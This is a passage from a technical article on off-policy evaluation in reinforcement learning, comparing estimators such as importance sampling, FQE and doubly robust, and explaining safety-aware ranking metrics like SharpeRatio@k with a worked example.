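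Importance sampling gave cautious estimates partly because of how the study recorded outcomes. Suppose every film pleases viewers 25% of the time, and a new policy recommends films missing from the log in 20% of cases. Those films add nothing to the estimate, so the estimated share of pleased viewers is only 0.8 × 25% = 20%, and the policy looks worse than the existing one. If we count displeased viewers instead, the estimate is 0.8 × 75% = 60%, below the true 75%, and the same policy looks better than the existing one. An evaluator who counts harmful outcomes therefore can't expect importance sampling to be as cautious as it was in this study.

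### A margin for error

The same study shows that importance weights can be more useful with a confidence bound. Kiyohara and colleagues built a training method that uses half of the log to compute a lower bound on the policy's performance. If the bound is below 95% of the existing policy's performance, the method pushes the policy back towards actions that did well in the log.

None of the 210 policies trained with the bound fell below the 95% limit. The ordinary reward model produced 83 policies below the limit, and the conservative one produced 47. Zero failures in 210 runs is compatible with an average failure rate of up to 1.4%. In a second experiment, on matching documents to labels, the method with the bound had no failures in 90 runs, while the other two failed in every run.

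These strong results don't verify the formal guarantee. The method uses the held-out half of the log throughout its 10,000 training steps, so the final policy isn't independent of the data used to test it. The policies also hardly ever recommended new films, even when the existing policy was worse than choosing at random. Viewers therefore missed some good recommendations, but the policies stayed close to behavior that the log had enough data to evaluate.

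### Equal errors with different consequences

The SCOPE-RL library includes a measure of the share of unsafe policies among the k that an estimator ranks highest. This measure is closer to an operator's problem than the false-pass rate, and it ignores unsafe policies outside the top k.

The library also includes SharpeRatio@k, named after a measure of investment performance:

SharpeRatio@k = (true value of the best shortlisted policy − J(π_b)) / (standard deviation of the shortlisted policies' true values)

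The numerator is the improvement an operator could get by trying all k policies and keeping the best. The denominator represents the risk of trying them, since a wide spread means some may be much worse than others.

Suppose the existing policy has violations in 6% of episodes and the limit for a new one is 5%. Two hypothetical estimators each misjudge one new policy's violation rate by seven percentage points. Estimator L's estimate is too low, which makes an unsafe policy look safe, and estimator H's is too high, which makes a safe policy look unsafe.

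| Policy | True violation rate | Estimator L | Estimator H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 2% | 9% |
| B | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| C | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| D | 8% | 1% | 8% |
| E | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Mean squared error (squared percentage points) | | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Spearman correlation | | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortlist of two | | D and A | B and C |
| Regret@2 (percentage points) | | 0 | 1 |
| Unsafe share of the shortlist | | 50% | 0% |
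| SharpeRatio@2 | | 1.3 | 6 |

Mean squared error and rank correlation do not distinguish between the two estimators. L has lower regret because its shortlist includes the best policy, A. But an operator who tried L's shortlist would also run policy D, which causes more violations than the existing policy. H's shortlist omits A but contains no unsafe policies.

For the SharpeRatio, we can measure performance as the share of episodes without a violation. L's best shortlisted policy improves on the existing one by 4 percentage points and the standard deviation is 3 points, so L's SharpeRatio is 1.3. H's best shortlisted policy improves on the existing one by 3 points, but the standard deviation is only 0.5, so H's SharpeRatio is 6.

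However, a high SharpeRatio@k does not mean that the shortlisted policies are safe. A shortlist of two policies with violation rates of 5.5% and 5.6% would score 0.5/0.05 = 10, which is higher than H's score, even though both policies exceed the limit. An evaluator with a fixed limit should therefore also report the share of shortlisted policies that exceed it.

### What each estimator can support

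The choice of estimator depends on what the evaluator knows about the behaviour policy and what decision the estimate has to support:

| Estimator | What it needs | What it returns | Typical error | Useful diagnostic | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Both policies' action probabilities, and some chance of every target action in the log | Expected cost or violation rate | Very noisy over long episodes, and misses harm from actions that the log lacks | Effective sample size and mean weight, though both can miss a rare hazard | Accepting or rejecting a policy with a confidence bound, if episodes are short or the policies are similar |
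| State-action ratios | Logged transitions and a good model of the ratios | Expected cost | Biased if the learned ratios are wrong | Whether the ratios average 1 | An estimate of expected cost over long episodes, but not the chance that an episode exceeds its cost limit |
| FQE | Logged transitions and a suitable regression model | Expected cost or violation rate | Wrong where the log is thin, and can greatly overestimate poor policies | Whether the estimate changes with the model, the settings or the number of rounds | A shortlist if the log is broad, but no guarantee without further assumptions |
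| Learned model of the environment | Logged transitions and accurate predictions over many steps | Simulated episodes, including their total costs | Prediction errors build up, and different policies may look alike | Prediction error several steps ahead on held-out episodes | A shortlist, and a search for possible failures to investigate |
| Doubly robust | Action probabilities and a learned Q-function | Expected cost or violation rate | Noisy with large weights, and biased if the weights and the Q-function are both wrong | Effective sample size, and how much the correction changes the FQE estimate | A confidence bound that is often narrower than importance sampling's, if the probabilities are known and the weights are moderate |
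| OPC and SoftOPC | A Q-function that chooses the policy's actions, episodes labelled as success or failure, and a class prior | A score with no fixed meaning as a rate | Ignores bad luck and actions outside the log | Correlation with true success among policies that have already run | A shortlist for a similar task and log, but not a check against a violation limit |
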